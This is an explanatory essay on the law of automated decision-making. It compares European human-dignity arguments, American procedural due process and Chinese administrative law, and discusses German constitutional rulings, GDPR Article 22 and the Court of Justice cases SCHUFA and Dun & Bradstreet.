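# Human dignity, due process and Chinese administrative law on delegating decisions to machines

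## Automated decisions and the legal duties that surround them

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about particular people, or to help officials and companies make them, such as who gets a benefit, a visa or a bank loan. Public authorities in Europe, China and the United States increasingly use it, as Ferrari Zumbini (2026) observes in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*, and lawmakers and courts have started to set limits. European lawyers tend to justify those limits by appeal to human dignity, and American lawyers by appeal to procedural due process, the US constitutional requirement of fair procedure before the state takes life, liberty or property. In China, the argument usually starts from the administration's duty to act lawfully and efficiently.

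One example can explain most of the vocabulary in this section. A woman who works irregular shifts in a warehouse claims housing benefit on a government website. The form asks for last month's pay, which happened to include a lot of overtime. The software multiplies the figure by twelve, compares the result with an income limit and displays a refusal, without any official looking at the claim.

### Who decides, and by what rule

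Her refusal is a solely automated decision, which is a decision about a person in which no human meaningfully weighs the outcome. Palmiotto (2024), in *When Is a Decision Automated?*, explains that European regulators require the human to have the authority and competence to influence the result and to consider all the relevant data. Simply accepting the output does not count. By that standard, her refusal would still be solely automated if an official had just clicked "confirm" that morning on a list of two hundred refusals that included hers. The same program can therefore produce a solely automated decision in one town and not in the next, depending on how each office uses it.

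A decision-support system scores or recommends, and a human formally decides. This would have been the case if the software had attached a fraud score to the claim and an official had then read the payslips and refused the claim.

Many procedures are hybrids, automated for some applicants or at some stages and handled by people for the rest. Norway's immigration directorate grants certain residence and citizenship applications automatically and passes the others to caseworkers. Under the EU regulation on ETIAS, a travel authorisation for visitors who need no visa, software issues the authorisation when its checks find no match, and national officials handle every application that produces one. In the European migration and asylum offices that Palmiotto studied, all solely automated decisions favoured the applicant.

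Much of the harm, though, happens at stages other than the decision itself. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office sorted visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and officials gave the groups rated riskier more scrutiny. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool as discriminatory, the Home Office replied that the tool only allocated applications and did not decide them. This was formally accurate, but applicants of some nationalities still waited longer and were refused more often. The Home Office dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case.

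Another Home Office system marks planned marriages red or green for signs of a sham. One of its risk factors is the age gap between the partners. A red mark can lead officials to interview the couple, visit their home or delay the wedding by up to seventy days. Software can also supply the evidence that a human relies on. A Canadian tribunal withdrew refugee status from two sisters, Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, mainly because a face-recognition comparison seemed to show they were Kenyan, not Somali. A court later found the decision unreasonable and procedurally unfair.

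Palmiotto concludes that legal categories built around the final decision miss most of what happens, and these cases support her conclusion. They all come from migration, and she asks for evidence from other fields, but the Dutch childcare benefit scandal suggests the same. Although the system did not make the decisions there either, its risk assessments helped push thousands of families into debt, and the authorities took more than a thousand children into care.

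The warehouse worker's form runs on a rule-based system, software that applies criteria people wrote in advance. People set the income limit and chose to multiply by twelve, and a programmer with access to the code could find the line that led to her refusal. A learned model is software whose criteria were derived from data and cannot always be stated as rules. A fraud score from such a model might rest on patterns in past claims that its developers would struggle to describe. The EU's AI Act makes roughly this distinction when it defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies regardless of the technology.

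Under a 2015 law, Italy assigned teachers to schools with an algorithm that was meant to combine each teacher's ranking with her preferences. Some highly ranked teachers got posts far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got their first choices. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that public bodies may use algorithms. But it annulled the assignments, Ferrari Zumbini reports, because the authorities had not made the software's criteria public and no human had meaningfully supervised it.

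Some laws give officials discretion, which is the power to choose between several lawful outcomes, such as waiving an income limit in cases of hardship. If the statute fixes the limit and allows no exceptions, only one outcome is lawful once the facts are established. Since 2018, German authorities have been allowed to issue fully automated acts only where they have no discretion. Austria adopted a different test in the same year, requiring explicit authorisation in law for any automated decision that harms a person's rights. The German test is clearer in principle, but it protects the warehouse worker less than it seems to, because nobody had any discretion over her claim. The software applied a fixed rule to a figure that misrepresented her income.

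### Five duties and what each is for

When a human official refuses a claim, the law in many countries imposes procedural duties, commonly notice, a hearing, reasons, an impartial decision-maker and review by a court. American judges have explained these duties at length, and Justia's *Procedural Due Process Civil*, an annotated section of the US Constitution, collects their rulings.

Notice is meant to tell a person what the authority proposes and what she can do to prevent it. The US Supreme Court requires notice reasonably calculated to reach the people concerned and to let them object. An authority that learns its letter never arrived may have to try again. In the housing example, the claimant first learns of any problem when the refusal appears on the screen, which is late for her to try to prevent it.

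A hearing gives the warehouse worker the chance to put her side to someone who can still act on it. In the American formula, it must come "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", but it does not have to be oral. Redish and Marshall (1986), in *Adjudicatory Independence and the Values of Procedural Due Process*, point out that appeal courts often decide on written briefs alone, and that technical evidence may be clearer on paper. A text box and an official who reads it might be enough for her to explain that the overtime was a one-off, but the form has no field for this.

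Under American law, the decider should state her reasons and the evidence she relied on, though she need not write a full judicial opinion. The person can then spot a mistake, and a reviewing body has something to review. "Income above limit" is a reason of sorts, but adding the annual figure would make it much better, because the claimant would see at once what the software had done with her overtime. France went further in 2016 and gave people a right of access to the source code of public algorithms. Source code would reveal a multiplication by twelve, but it would probably tell a person very little about a fraud score produced by machine learning. Ferrari Zumbini also doubts whether source code is enough to make a system's logic intelligible.

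An impartial decider has no stake in the result and has not made up her mind beforehand. The US Supreme Court disqualified a state optometry board of private practitioners from trying optometrists who worked for corporations, because its members stood to gain from ruling against them. Redish and Marshall regard impartiality as the one duty that no procedure can do without. Notice, a hearing and counsel are worthless to a claimant if the decider will rule against her whatever the evidence. Software may be more impartial than a person because it has no income to protect and no grudges. Ferrari Zumbini counts the removal of human bias among the benefits of automation, but adds that people may build or train an algorithm on biased information. The agency that pays a benefit also usually chooses the software that decides claims for it.

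Judicial review lets someone outside the administration examine whether a decision is legal. This duty varies more than the others. According to Justia, American due process may not require judicial review at all, so the right to go to court often depends on statute. China has both courts that hear such cases and administrative reconsideration, in which a government body reviews a contested official act. A hearing and a review together let people challenge a decision, present their own case and have it decided again, which writers on automation often call contestation.

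### Dignitary and instrumental reasons

Each of these duties takes money and time, and lawyers justify them in two ways. An instrumental reason for a procedure holds only because the procedure leads to better decisions. If someone had heard the warehouse worker, she would have explained the overtime and received her benefit. A dignitary reason holds even if the procedure does not improve accuracy. If her income had been above the limit however it was calculated, a hearing could not have changed the result, and the only instrumental reason to give her one would be that nobody can tell in advance which refusals are wrong. The dignitary reason would still hold, because she can give an account of herself, and on this view the state owes her the chance to do so before it decides about her.

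Fortescue, an eighteenth-century English judge, observed that even God did not sentence Adam before calling on him to make his defence, and lawyers still repeat the remark. God already knew the facts, so the hearing cannot have been meant to inform him.

English courts are still working out what procedural fairness requires in practice. In *R (on the application of Brockie) v Parole Board* (2025), the judge had to decide what an earlier prisoners' case, *Osborn*, required of the Parole Board, which decides on release. Another judge had read *Osborn* as forbidding a "results-led approach", in which a prisoner gets an oral hearing only if it looks likely to help him win. The judge in *Brockie* connected that reading with Lord Reed's analysis in *Osborn* of the purposes of procedural fairness. If the only purpose were to reach accurate decisions, a results-led approach would be hard to fault.

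Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, lists justificatory concerns about algorithms alongside dignitary and instrumental ones. Justificatory concerns are about whether an algorithm's reasoning is a legitimate basis for the decision, and they can be instrumental or dignitary. A person may object to a strange criterion because it will produce errors, or because she thinks nobody should judge her by it even if it predicts well. Kaminski concludes that only individual rights fully answer dignitary and justificatory concerns, while error and bias also call for regulation of whole systems. The distinction between instrumental and dignitary reasons for a hearing matters more for machines than for clerks. Someone who accepts only instrumental reasons should be willing to give up the hearing once software is accurate enough, but accuracy alone cannot settle the matter for someone who accepts dignitary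 reasons.

### Which law binds whom

Three bodies of law can apply to the same refusal. Constitutional law limits what the state may do, and in the United States and much of Europe courts can enforce those limits even against the legislature. Administrative law is the ordinary law governing how public authorities act, and in daily practice most of the five duties come from it. Data protection law governs how anyone, including the state, handles personal information.

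The Fourteenth Amendment, which applies due process to the American states, begins its commands with "No State shall", so a private landlord who rejects a tenant with the same software as the housing office owes her no constitutional hearing. In 2019, Kaminski found that American law left the use of algorithms in credit, hiring and firing largely unregulated. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions applies to decisions by both public and private bodies, and China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also covers both companies and state bodies. The EU's AI Act takes a different approach, borrowing from product safety law and placing most of its duties on the firms that make AI systems and the organisations that use them.

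Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012) gives every person a right to good administration by EU institutions. National authorities must comply with the Charter only when they implement EU law, according to the European Commission's *Know your rights*. A French housing office that applies purely French rules is therefore bound by French law rather than the Charter.

### Three traditions that overlap

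The legal texts do not divide neatly into dignitary reasons for Europe, instrumental reasons for America and neither for China. Article 41 of the Charter guarantees impartial handling, a hearing before any adverse individual measure, access to one's file and reasons for the decision, and an American lawyer would recognise nearly all of this as due process. German constitutional lawyers have the object formula, under which treating a person as a mere object of state action violates dignity. But the GDPR's preamble also gives instrumental grounds for its rule on automated decisions, including inaccurate data and discriminatory effects.

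American law also has a strand concerned with dignity, though its leading test conceals it. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* in 1976, the Supreme Court has decided how much process is due by weighing the person's interest and the risk of error against the government's interest, including cost. Mashaw, in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, objected that this test attended to technique and neglected the question of value. In 1980 the Court said that procedural due process has two central concerns, preventing mistaken deprivations and promoting participation and dialogue by the people affected. It had already said in cases on coerced confessions that the risk of a false confession was not the only interest at stake.

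Redish and Marshall doubt that much of this strand is sound. They imagine an official who announces that his mind is made up and then invites the person to speak. Taking part seems pointless, so they infer that people value participation because it might change the result. The only value they find truly separate from accuracy is "revelation", the interest in learning the reasons for a decision even when it cannot change, and they suspect that officials would often invent those reasons. Their argument is strong against a hearing before someone who will not listen, but weaker against Adam's hearing, where the decider listens but has nothing to learn. A very accurate machine brings us closer to Adam's case.

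Article 38 of China's constitution also declares the personal dignity of citizens inviolable, and it prohibits insult, libel and false accusation. Its drafters wrote in 1982, when the public humiliations of the Cultural Revolution were a recent memory, and the wording suggests that they were thinking more of abuse and slander than of a right to a hearing before an office refuses a claim. A Chinese lawyer could therefore cite the article to challenge a housing office's automated refusal, but would have to read it somewhat broadly.

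## The European argument from human dignity

Germany's constitution, like China's, declares human dignity inviolable. The German declaration is in Article 1, and the Federal Constitutional Court has applied it to new situations since the 1950s. European lawyers who object to machines judging people rely heavily on two of the court's rulings. Both concerned government questionnaires, so their relevance to software needs some explanation.

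### From Kant to the object formula

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, "never simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end". Ulgen, in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, regards Kant's account of dignity as the most sophisticated. Kant's rule allows us to use other people's services. A passenger uses a taxi driver to get home, but does not treat him simply as a means, because the driver chose the work and earns money from it. Later philosophers turned Kant's principle into a test. Christine Korsgaard, cited in Orwat's *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (2024), asks whether the other person could consent to the way we treat her. Coercion and deception fail this test because they leave her no chance to choose.

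By this test the warehouse worker has no obvious complaint. She applied for housing benefit voluntarily, nobody lied to her, and she would probably have agreed to let software do the calculations. Kant's argument alone therefore does not justify a rule against automated refusals.

West Germany's Basic Law of 1949 made dignity a legal standard. Article 1 obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. The state can limit most other rights in the Basic Law if it has a good enough reason, but it cannot limit dignity, even by constitutional amendment. Anyone who proves a violation of dignity therefore wins, which gives judges a strong motive to define violations narrowly.

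In 1956 the constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig proposed the object formula, under which the state violates dignity when it degrades an actual human being to an object, a mere means, an interchangeable quantity. He described the violation but left dignity itself undefined, which suits courts because judges can agree that an act is degrading without agreeing on a theory of human worth. The formula cannot prohibit equal treatment, so a program does not violate it merely by giving the same answer to any two people with the same data, although the phrase "interchangeable quantity" seems to fit that case. An official who applies a rule fairly also treats such people alike.

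The Court acknowledged this difficulty in December 1970, when it upheld a constitutional amendment on secret surveillance. It conceded that the formula could only indicate a direction, since people are often mere objects of the law, which they have to obey whatever their interests. It therefore added what Orwat calls the subject formula. Under this formula, the state can make people pay a tax they dislike, but it may not treat them in a way that fundamentally calls into question their standing as subjects by failing to respect the value they have for their own sake.

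### The holiday questions and the census

In the early 1960s a woman in Bavaria refused to complete the sixty-question form for the microcensus, a compulsory government survey of one per cent of the population. Some of the questions asked who in the household had taken a holiday of five days or more, where they had gone, how they had travelled and what kind of place they had stayed in. The district office fined her 100 marks. She went to the local court, which thought the holiday questions unconstitutional and referred the matter to Germany's Constitutional Court in October 1963.

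In its *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969), the Federal Constitutional Court stated that treating a person as a mere object of the state would violate human dignity. The state would also violate dignity if it claimed the power to register and catalogue someone's entire personality by compulsion, even for anonymous statistics, because it would be treating the person as a thing open to analysis in every respect. The court nevertheless upheld the survey questions about holidays. It reasoned that holidays are conduct in the outside world and do not belong to the innermost part of private life, that the statisticians would make the answers anonymous, and that a member of a community has to tolerate surveys the state needs for planning.

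The judges set the limit in the famous sentence high, and the survey did not reach it, so the sentence did not decide the case.

In the 1960s, while the case was pending, German authorities automated routine mass procedures in finance, welfare and personnel for the first time, according to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*. A paper of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, described comprehensive legislation to protect privacy against data processing as new territory. In December 1970 the government commissioned an expert opinion on the subject from Wilhelm Steinmüller, a law professor in Regensburg. His group delivered its report the following July, and German writers often trace the phrase "informational self-determination" to it.

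The phrase became law through a dispute over a full census planned for 1983. Officials would ask everyone for their name, address, religion, main source of income, education and workplace, and how they got to work. Thirty people brought constitutional complaints, challenging both the questions and the rules on how the answers could be used. Statistical offices could compare names and addresses with the local civil registers and correct the registers, though the statute forbade officials to use what they learned this way against the person concerned. The offices could also pass individual records, without names, to ministries and municipalities.

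Despite that ban, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) struck down the transfers to registers, ministries and municipalities. It allowed transfers to researchers, who would receive neither names nor addresses, and upheld the questions on condition that parliament added procedural safeguards. It also announced the right to informational self-determination, under which people in principle decide for themselves who learns and uses facts about them. The state may restrict this right only for an overriding public interest and under a clear and proportionate statute.

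In 1969 the judges' reasoning had depended a great deal on the kind of fact, and they treated information about a holiday as harmless. The 1983 passage that Celeste and De Gregorio quote in *Digital Humanism* explains what had changed. Computers can store facts about a person indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them into a nearly complete profile, and the person has no adequate way to check its accuracy or control its use. The judges concluded that automated processing had left no data "unimportant", since a trivial fact can become significant when combined with others.

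The Court derived the new right from the free development of personality in Article 2, read together with dignity in Article 1. Although the right draws on dignity, it is not absolute. The judges expressly found that the census questions did not catalogue people in a way that dignity forbids, and they did not hold in either case that the state had breached Article 1 taken alone.

### From the catalogue to the verdict

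Neither ruling was about automated decisions, and the rule against them came from France. As Celeste and De Gregorio note, the judges of 1983 considered what authorities might do with census data, including enforcing tax and welfare law, but not whether a machine might make the decisions.

In 1976 the French government introduced a data protection bill whose second article barred courts and administrators from assessing human behaviour solely by automated processing. The law Parliament passed in 1978 was stricter for judges, who could not base a decision assessing human behaviour on an automated profile even in part. Administrators and companies could use a profile, but not as the sole basis for such a decision. The Senate's law committee wanted judicial decisions to remain "certainly fallible, but essentially human". It argued that people should not escape their responsibilities, least of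 all the responsibility of judging one another.

This reason concerns the judge, who must not use a machine to avoid responsibility. When the European Commission proposed a similar rule for the whole Community in 1990, its reason concerned the person judged. It argued that she has an interest in taking part in decisions that are important to her, and that she loses her influence if a powerful institution decides on the basis of her "data shadow" alone. The rule entered the Data Protection Directive in 1995. Two years later, the German lawyers Ulrich Dammann and Spiros Simitis used the language of 1969 in a commentary on the Directive. According to Orwat, they argued that a purely computerised assessment of someone's personality from stored data ignores her individuality and degrades her to a mere object of computer operations.

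Moving from "do not catalogue a person" to "do not let a machine alone judge a person" therefore requires an extra premise. The wrong that the Court described in 1969 was holding a complete inventory of someone. The extra premise is that an office also wrongs a person when it decides about her from a file without anyone engaging with her, because the file then takes her place. This hardly depends on how complete the file is, and a thin, perfectly accurate one would be enough. The 1969 judges would not have objected to a thin file, so the premise comes from the later commentators and needs its own defence.

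The European rule on automated decisions is now in Article 22 of the GDPR. Neither that article nor the recital explaining it mentions human dignity. Celeste and De Gregorio argue that Europe adopted the idea from France because it fitted constitutional values that the member states already shared. This is plausible, but before 1995 France was the only country with such a rule.

They find the principle stated openly in Article 12 of the 1947 constitution of Bremen, a German city-state, which begins "Der Mensch steht höher als Technik und Maschine" (the human being stands higher than technology and machine). The next paragraph lets the legislature restrict or ban technical devices to protect human personality. The drafters were almost certainly not thinking of databases, a word that first appeared in English in 1955. The ranking also does not settle which tasks a machine may perform. A housing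 office that uses machines to pay claims in a day instead of two months could fairly say that its technology serves people.

### Why the Americans went the other way

In the same year as the French bill, the US Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending. One amendment let lenders consider an applicant's age in a scoring system if the system was "demonstrably and statistically sound" and did not count old age against applicants. Congress thus gave statistical scoring a freedom it did not give to a loan officer's hunch, whereas French legislators distrusted decisions based on calculation alone.

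Meg Leta Jones found the same contrast more widely in *The Right to a Human in the Loop* (2017), a history of how European and American lawmakers dealt with automation. She argues that European lawmakers saw automated processing as a threat to the dignity of the person whose data was processed, and created a right to a human in the loop, a person who takes part in the decision. American lawmakers saw computers as fair and objective and encouraged full automation.

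Whitman (2004), in *The Two Western Cultures of Privacy*, offers an explanation, although his subject is privacy. He argues that continental privacy law protects a person's standing in the eyes of others, through rights over her image, her name and what people learn about her, while American privacy law protects liberty against the state, above all at home. He has seen Europeans grow angry on learning that American merchants can look up the full credit history of customers who have never defaulted. Americans are just as astonished that European governments can veto a baby's name.

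A machine holds no grudges, so someone who mainly fears officials has a reason to welcome it. But it also has no regard for the people it judges, so it looks worse to someone who mainly fears disrespect. This inference goes beyond what Whitman wrote, but it fits Jones's history well. It has limits, because Whitman insists that the difference is relative, and a culture of dignity does not always protect people from the state. He cites a study finding that telephones were tapped in France and Germany at ten to thirty times the American rate.

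Whitman also disputes the usual account of where the European law of dignity came from, which Celeste and De Gregorio give. In their account, the concentration camps reduced people to serial numbers, post-war constitutions responded by putting dignity first, and the law must not reduce anyone to digits again. Whitman traces the law of dignity back to the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when courts protected only the honour of people of high rank. He says this protection spread to everyone over time, partly under fascism, which promised equal honour to all members of the nation.

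If Whitman is right, the claimant who resents a machine's refusal is asking for the attention of a person of some standing, which only a gentleman could once expect. Her claim may still be a good one, but it is harder to present as an intuition that all people share. Whitman doubts that any intuitions about privacy are universal.

### Judged by something that cannot recognise you

The strongest form of the dignity argument holds even if machines make no mistakes. It starts from the right to be valued and respected as a person in society, which the Federal Constitutional Court affirmed in 1969. Some official decisions only record a fact, such as a date of birth, but others judge a person, for example whether she is honest, has tried hard enough to find work or is in a genuine marriage.

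To judge a person's conduct respectfully, the judge has to see her as someone who leads her own life and whose explanation could change what her conduct means. Orwat finds a version of this condition in the work of the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, who holds that we treat people as individuals only if we give proper weight to evidence of how they have shaped their own lives and do not disparage their capacity to choose. Software that sorts people into categories does not meet this condition, because it matches her data to a group, often one constructed entirely from data about other people, and cannot recognise her as a person. On this view, an authority that leaves the judgment to such a system wrongs her even if the result is correct, because it withholds recognition that it owed her.

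In 2020, when the pandemic kept students from sitting their exams, algorithms calculated grades from past performance. Ulgen objects that this reduced individual students to statistics. Many students complained simply that their grades were wrong. The dignity argument also covers a student who received exactly the grade she would have earned, because nobody had judged any of her work from that year.

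Celeste and De Gregorio make a different, weaker version of this argument. They imagine a future machine that understands 99.9 per cent of human nature, and they argue that the law protects the remaining 0.1 per cent, the part of a person that no machine could grasp. This makes the wrong depend on the machine missing something, but an overworked human official misses much more than 0.1 per cent. The argument from recognition avoids this problem because it would apply even to a machine that missed nothing.

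However, the argument also has an awkward implication for ordinary bureaucracy. An official who confirms two hundred refusals with one click does not recognise the people refused either. If failure to recognise a person is the wrong, much of ordinary bureaucracy commits it, and a human signature does not correct it. Defenders of the argument can accept this. In the 1969 order, the judges wrote of limits to administrative "depersonalisation", and they were not thinking of computers making decisions.

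The German lawyers Mario Martini and David Nink, whose view Orwat reports, argue instead that analysing someone's data by algorithm disregards her as a subject only when the procedure imposes adverse consequences and gives her no appropriate way to defend herself. In their view, she needs to be told of the automation, get the main reasons on request, be able to give her side and have the decision reviewed if necessary. The warehouse worker could win under this test too, since the form gave her no way to explain the overtime. But her complaint would be that she had no chance to reply, and the office could fix that without putting a human in charge of every claim.

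The two readings differ on whether dignity entitles people to a human judge or to an effective answer. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed in all its purposes, including dignity, and wants the law to foster human agency by other means. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, finds no general justification for such a right.

### Is dignity too vague to decide cases?

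In *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, McCrudden (2008) raises a broader objection that is not limited to machines. He argues that judges in many countries invoke dignity but, beyond a basic minimum, share little understanding of what it requires. Its meaning varies between jurisdictions and often changes within one. It gives judges more discretion instead of constraining them, which is part of its appeal to them. He adds that what Kant meant by dignity is notoriously contested. Schopenhauer made a similar complaint in 1837, when he called human dignity the shibboleth of "perplexed and empty-headed moralists".

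McCrudden notes that American judges have appealed to dignity to remove restrictions on abortion, and that French authorities have appealed to it to restrict dwarf throwing, an entertainment in which customers threw a person of short stature onto a mattress. Manuel Wackenheim, who made his living from being thrown, also appealed to dignity, arguing that it consisted in having a job.

Automated decisions raise the same difficulty. One claimant may feel degraded when a program refuses her, while another would rather type her debts into a form than recite them to a clerk who might know her mother. Without further argument, dignity favours neither of them. Celeste and De Gregorio themselves raise a problem of consistency. If a decision made solely by a machine violates dignity, and dignity allows no exceptions, then no statute or consent could authorise one, yet European law authorises some.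 They answer that people can ask for a human to step in afterwards, and so restore the human element. That is a sensible safeguard, but it brings their position close to Martini and Nink's.

The best reply to McCrudden starts from his concession that dignity has a basic minimum content. Every human being has intrinsic worth, others must respect it, and the state exists for the sake of individuals and not the reverse. This minimum is thin, but it does exclude some things. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have used the innocent people on board as a means of saving others. The court relied on the object formula, even though the government had a serious reason for the law.

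In most cases, though, courts have applied dignity through narrower rules, which have become fairly precise. Orwat traces these rules from rulings in 1969 and 1983 to a 2023 ruling on police software that links existing databases. The Court found that such analysis can come close to producing full profiles of people. It stressed that people and supervisory bodies must be able to scrutinise an algorithm to find and correct its errors, and warned that self-learning systems can drift so far from their original human programming that their results become hard to check. These rules leave German judges much less freedom than McCrudden's objection suggests.

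His point about other countries still holds, because the word's precision comes from seventy years of one court's decisions, and a judge elsewhere does not acquire that case law by adopting the word. Even in Germany, the rules support the narrower of the two readings better than the strong one. They require that people can have a machine's result examined and corrected, but none of the rulings from 1969, 1983 or 2023 holds that a human being must make the decision.

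## The European rule against solely automated decisions

None of the German rulings requires a human to make the decision, so anyone in Europe who wants to insist on a human decision-maker must rely on legislation, chiefly Article 22 of the GDPR. The rule derives from the French law of 1978, but its wording changed over time, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether it banned anything.

### From a French ban to a European right

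The French ban covered only decisions that assessed someone's behaviour with the help of an automated profile. The law's next article gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results that an institution used against them.

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive kept the link to profiles, covering decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things like a person's work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. French law had forbidden decisions of this kind, but the Directive required member states to grant every person a right "not to be subject" to them. Directives take effect through national laws, and governments understood this right differently. Belgium prohibited the decisions. Under the UK's Data Protection Act 1998, individuals had to write to an organisation and demand that it not make decisions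 about them by computer alone, which few people would think of doing before something had gone wrong.

The GDPR replaced the Directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Article 22 keeps the phrase "not to be subject" but drops the requirement that the processing evaluate someone's personality. Software that multiplies the warehouse worker's pay by twelve does not assess her conduct, so the French law of 1978 would not have protected her, and a claim under the Directive would have been doubtful. Article 22 does cover her. EU guidance counts even a speeding fine as an automated decision if it is based only on speed camera evidence.

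The Directive had also allowed software to decide on a contract when the decision granted the customer's request. Article 22 does not distinguish between granting and refusing a request, so a bank that approves loans automatically needs a legal ground, even though customers whose loans are approved are unlikely to complain.

### Conditions, exceptions and safeguards

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three conditions that must all hold for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing (a token human check does not change this), and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention as examples of decisions with similarly significant effects.

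The warehouse worker's refusal meets all three conditions. The housing office may still have acted lawfully, because Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on her explicit consent. The office has no contract with her, and consent is a weak basis because she needs the benefit and cannot get it anywhere else. The remaining exception is legislation, which differs considerably between member states.

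An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that statute, but the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that they must include the same three. Software may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, for these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

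These safeguards take effect only after the machine has decided, so a person whose case falls under an exception gets a decision from software and then a chance to respond. In all other cases, a human has to weigh the case before any decision is made. Article 22 therefore contains both readings of dignity from the German debate, the entitlement to a human judge and the entitlement to an effective reply. How broad the exceptions are determines which one most people get.

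### A ban, or a right to object?

If Article 22 is a ban, a company breaks it by making any solely automated decision that the article covers, unless an exception applies. If it only gives people a right to object, the company can make these decisions until someone objects. Few people would, because they often do not know that software made the decision.

The wording favours the weaker reading. The article grants a "right", and it appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, alongside access and erasure, which people have to request. EU legislators adopted the GDPR and a directive on data processing by the police on the same day in April 2016. The directive's equivalent article tells member states to prohibit such decisions, which suggests that the legislators would have written a prohibition into the GDPR if they had wanted one.

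The best argument for reading Article 22 as a prohibition comes from its exceptions. If a company could automate decisions until someone objected, it would not need anyone's explicit consent, and the consent exception would be pointless. The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that issued guidance on EU data law until 2018, read Article 22 as a prohibition in its 2017 guidelines. The Court of Justice agreed in December 2023, describing a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not the person concerned invokes it.

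### SCHUFA, and the score that settles the matter

The Court took that position in its first judgment on Article 22, forty-five years after the French law. A German woman could not get a loan after SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency, gave a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

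The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so the applicant sued the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges there saw a gap, because SCHUFA and the bank could each send her to the other. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but claimed not to decide anything, while the bank made the decision but could not explain a score it had bought.

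The Court of Justice held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates the probability that someone will repay, if a third party "draws strongly" on that figure to enter into, carry out or end a contract with that person. The Court read "decision" broadly, partly because a narrow reading would have let companies avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

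The judgment set no threshold for "strongly". A lender that refuses nineteen out of twenty low scorers presumably meets that test, while one that treats the score as one factor among several probably does not. Much will depend on evidence of how lenders use scores, which regulators can demand but applicants do not have.

The reasoning applies well beyond credit. If a contractor supplies the housing office with fraud scores and officials refuse nearly everyone with a high one, the contractor would probably need an exception of its own, even though officials sign every refusal. The judgment is less useful for tools like the Home Office's visa system, which determined how closely officials looked at an application. Such a risk rating makes a refusal more likely but is far from deciding it.

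### Dun & Bradstreet, and what an explanation contains

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know how it was made. The GDPR gives her a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but for years it was unclear how much information that required. The answer came from a dispute in Vienna over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. The phone company refused a customer because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her insufficiently creditworthy. An Austrian court ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The city authority responsible for enforcing the order then decided that the agency had already said enough, and the customer went back to court.

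On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that an organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the particular result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result.

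That suggestion suits the warehouse worker well. She would see the mistake immediately if she were told, "We estimated your yearly income by multiplying last month's pay by twelve, and a lower monthly figure would have qualified." Such an explanation is less useful when the decision comes from a learned model. An organisation can usually work out which change in the inputs would have altered a score, even when nobody can state the model's criteria as rules. But this does little to show whether the model should have used that input, so it helps a person correct her data more than dispute the standard.

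The agency had also claimed trade secrecy. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Rijo notes that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

### Human re-examination in security cases

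The GDPR does not govern most of what police and intelligence services do with data. In that area, the Court of Justice has imposed a separate requirement, based on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, that is stricter than Article 22 in one respect.

In 2017 the Court reviewed a draft agreement under which Canada would receive air passenger records from the EU and compare them by computer with databases and risk models. The judges observed that the data were unverified and that the models would inevitably make some mistakes. They required officials to re-examine every match individually, by non-automated means, before taking any measure against a passenger. The Court repeated the requirement in its 2020 ruling on French legislation that let intelligence services scan telephone and internet traffic data for signs of terrorism.

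In 2022 the Court applied the same reasoning to the EU directive on passenger records, which a Belgian human rights association had challenged. Human reviewers had found that at least five out of six people the automated checks flagged in 2018 and 2019 were wrong matches. The Court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It ruled out self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria without human intervention, because it might then be impossible to understand why a program had selected someone, leaving that person with no effective way to challenge the result in court.

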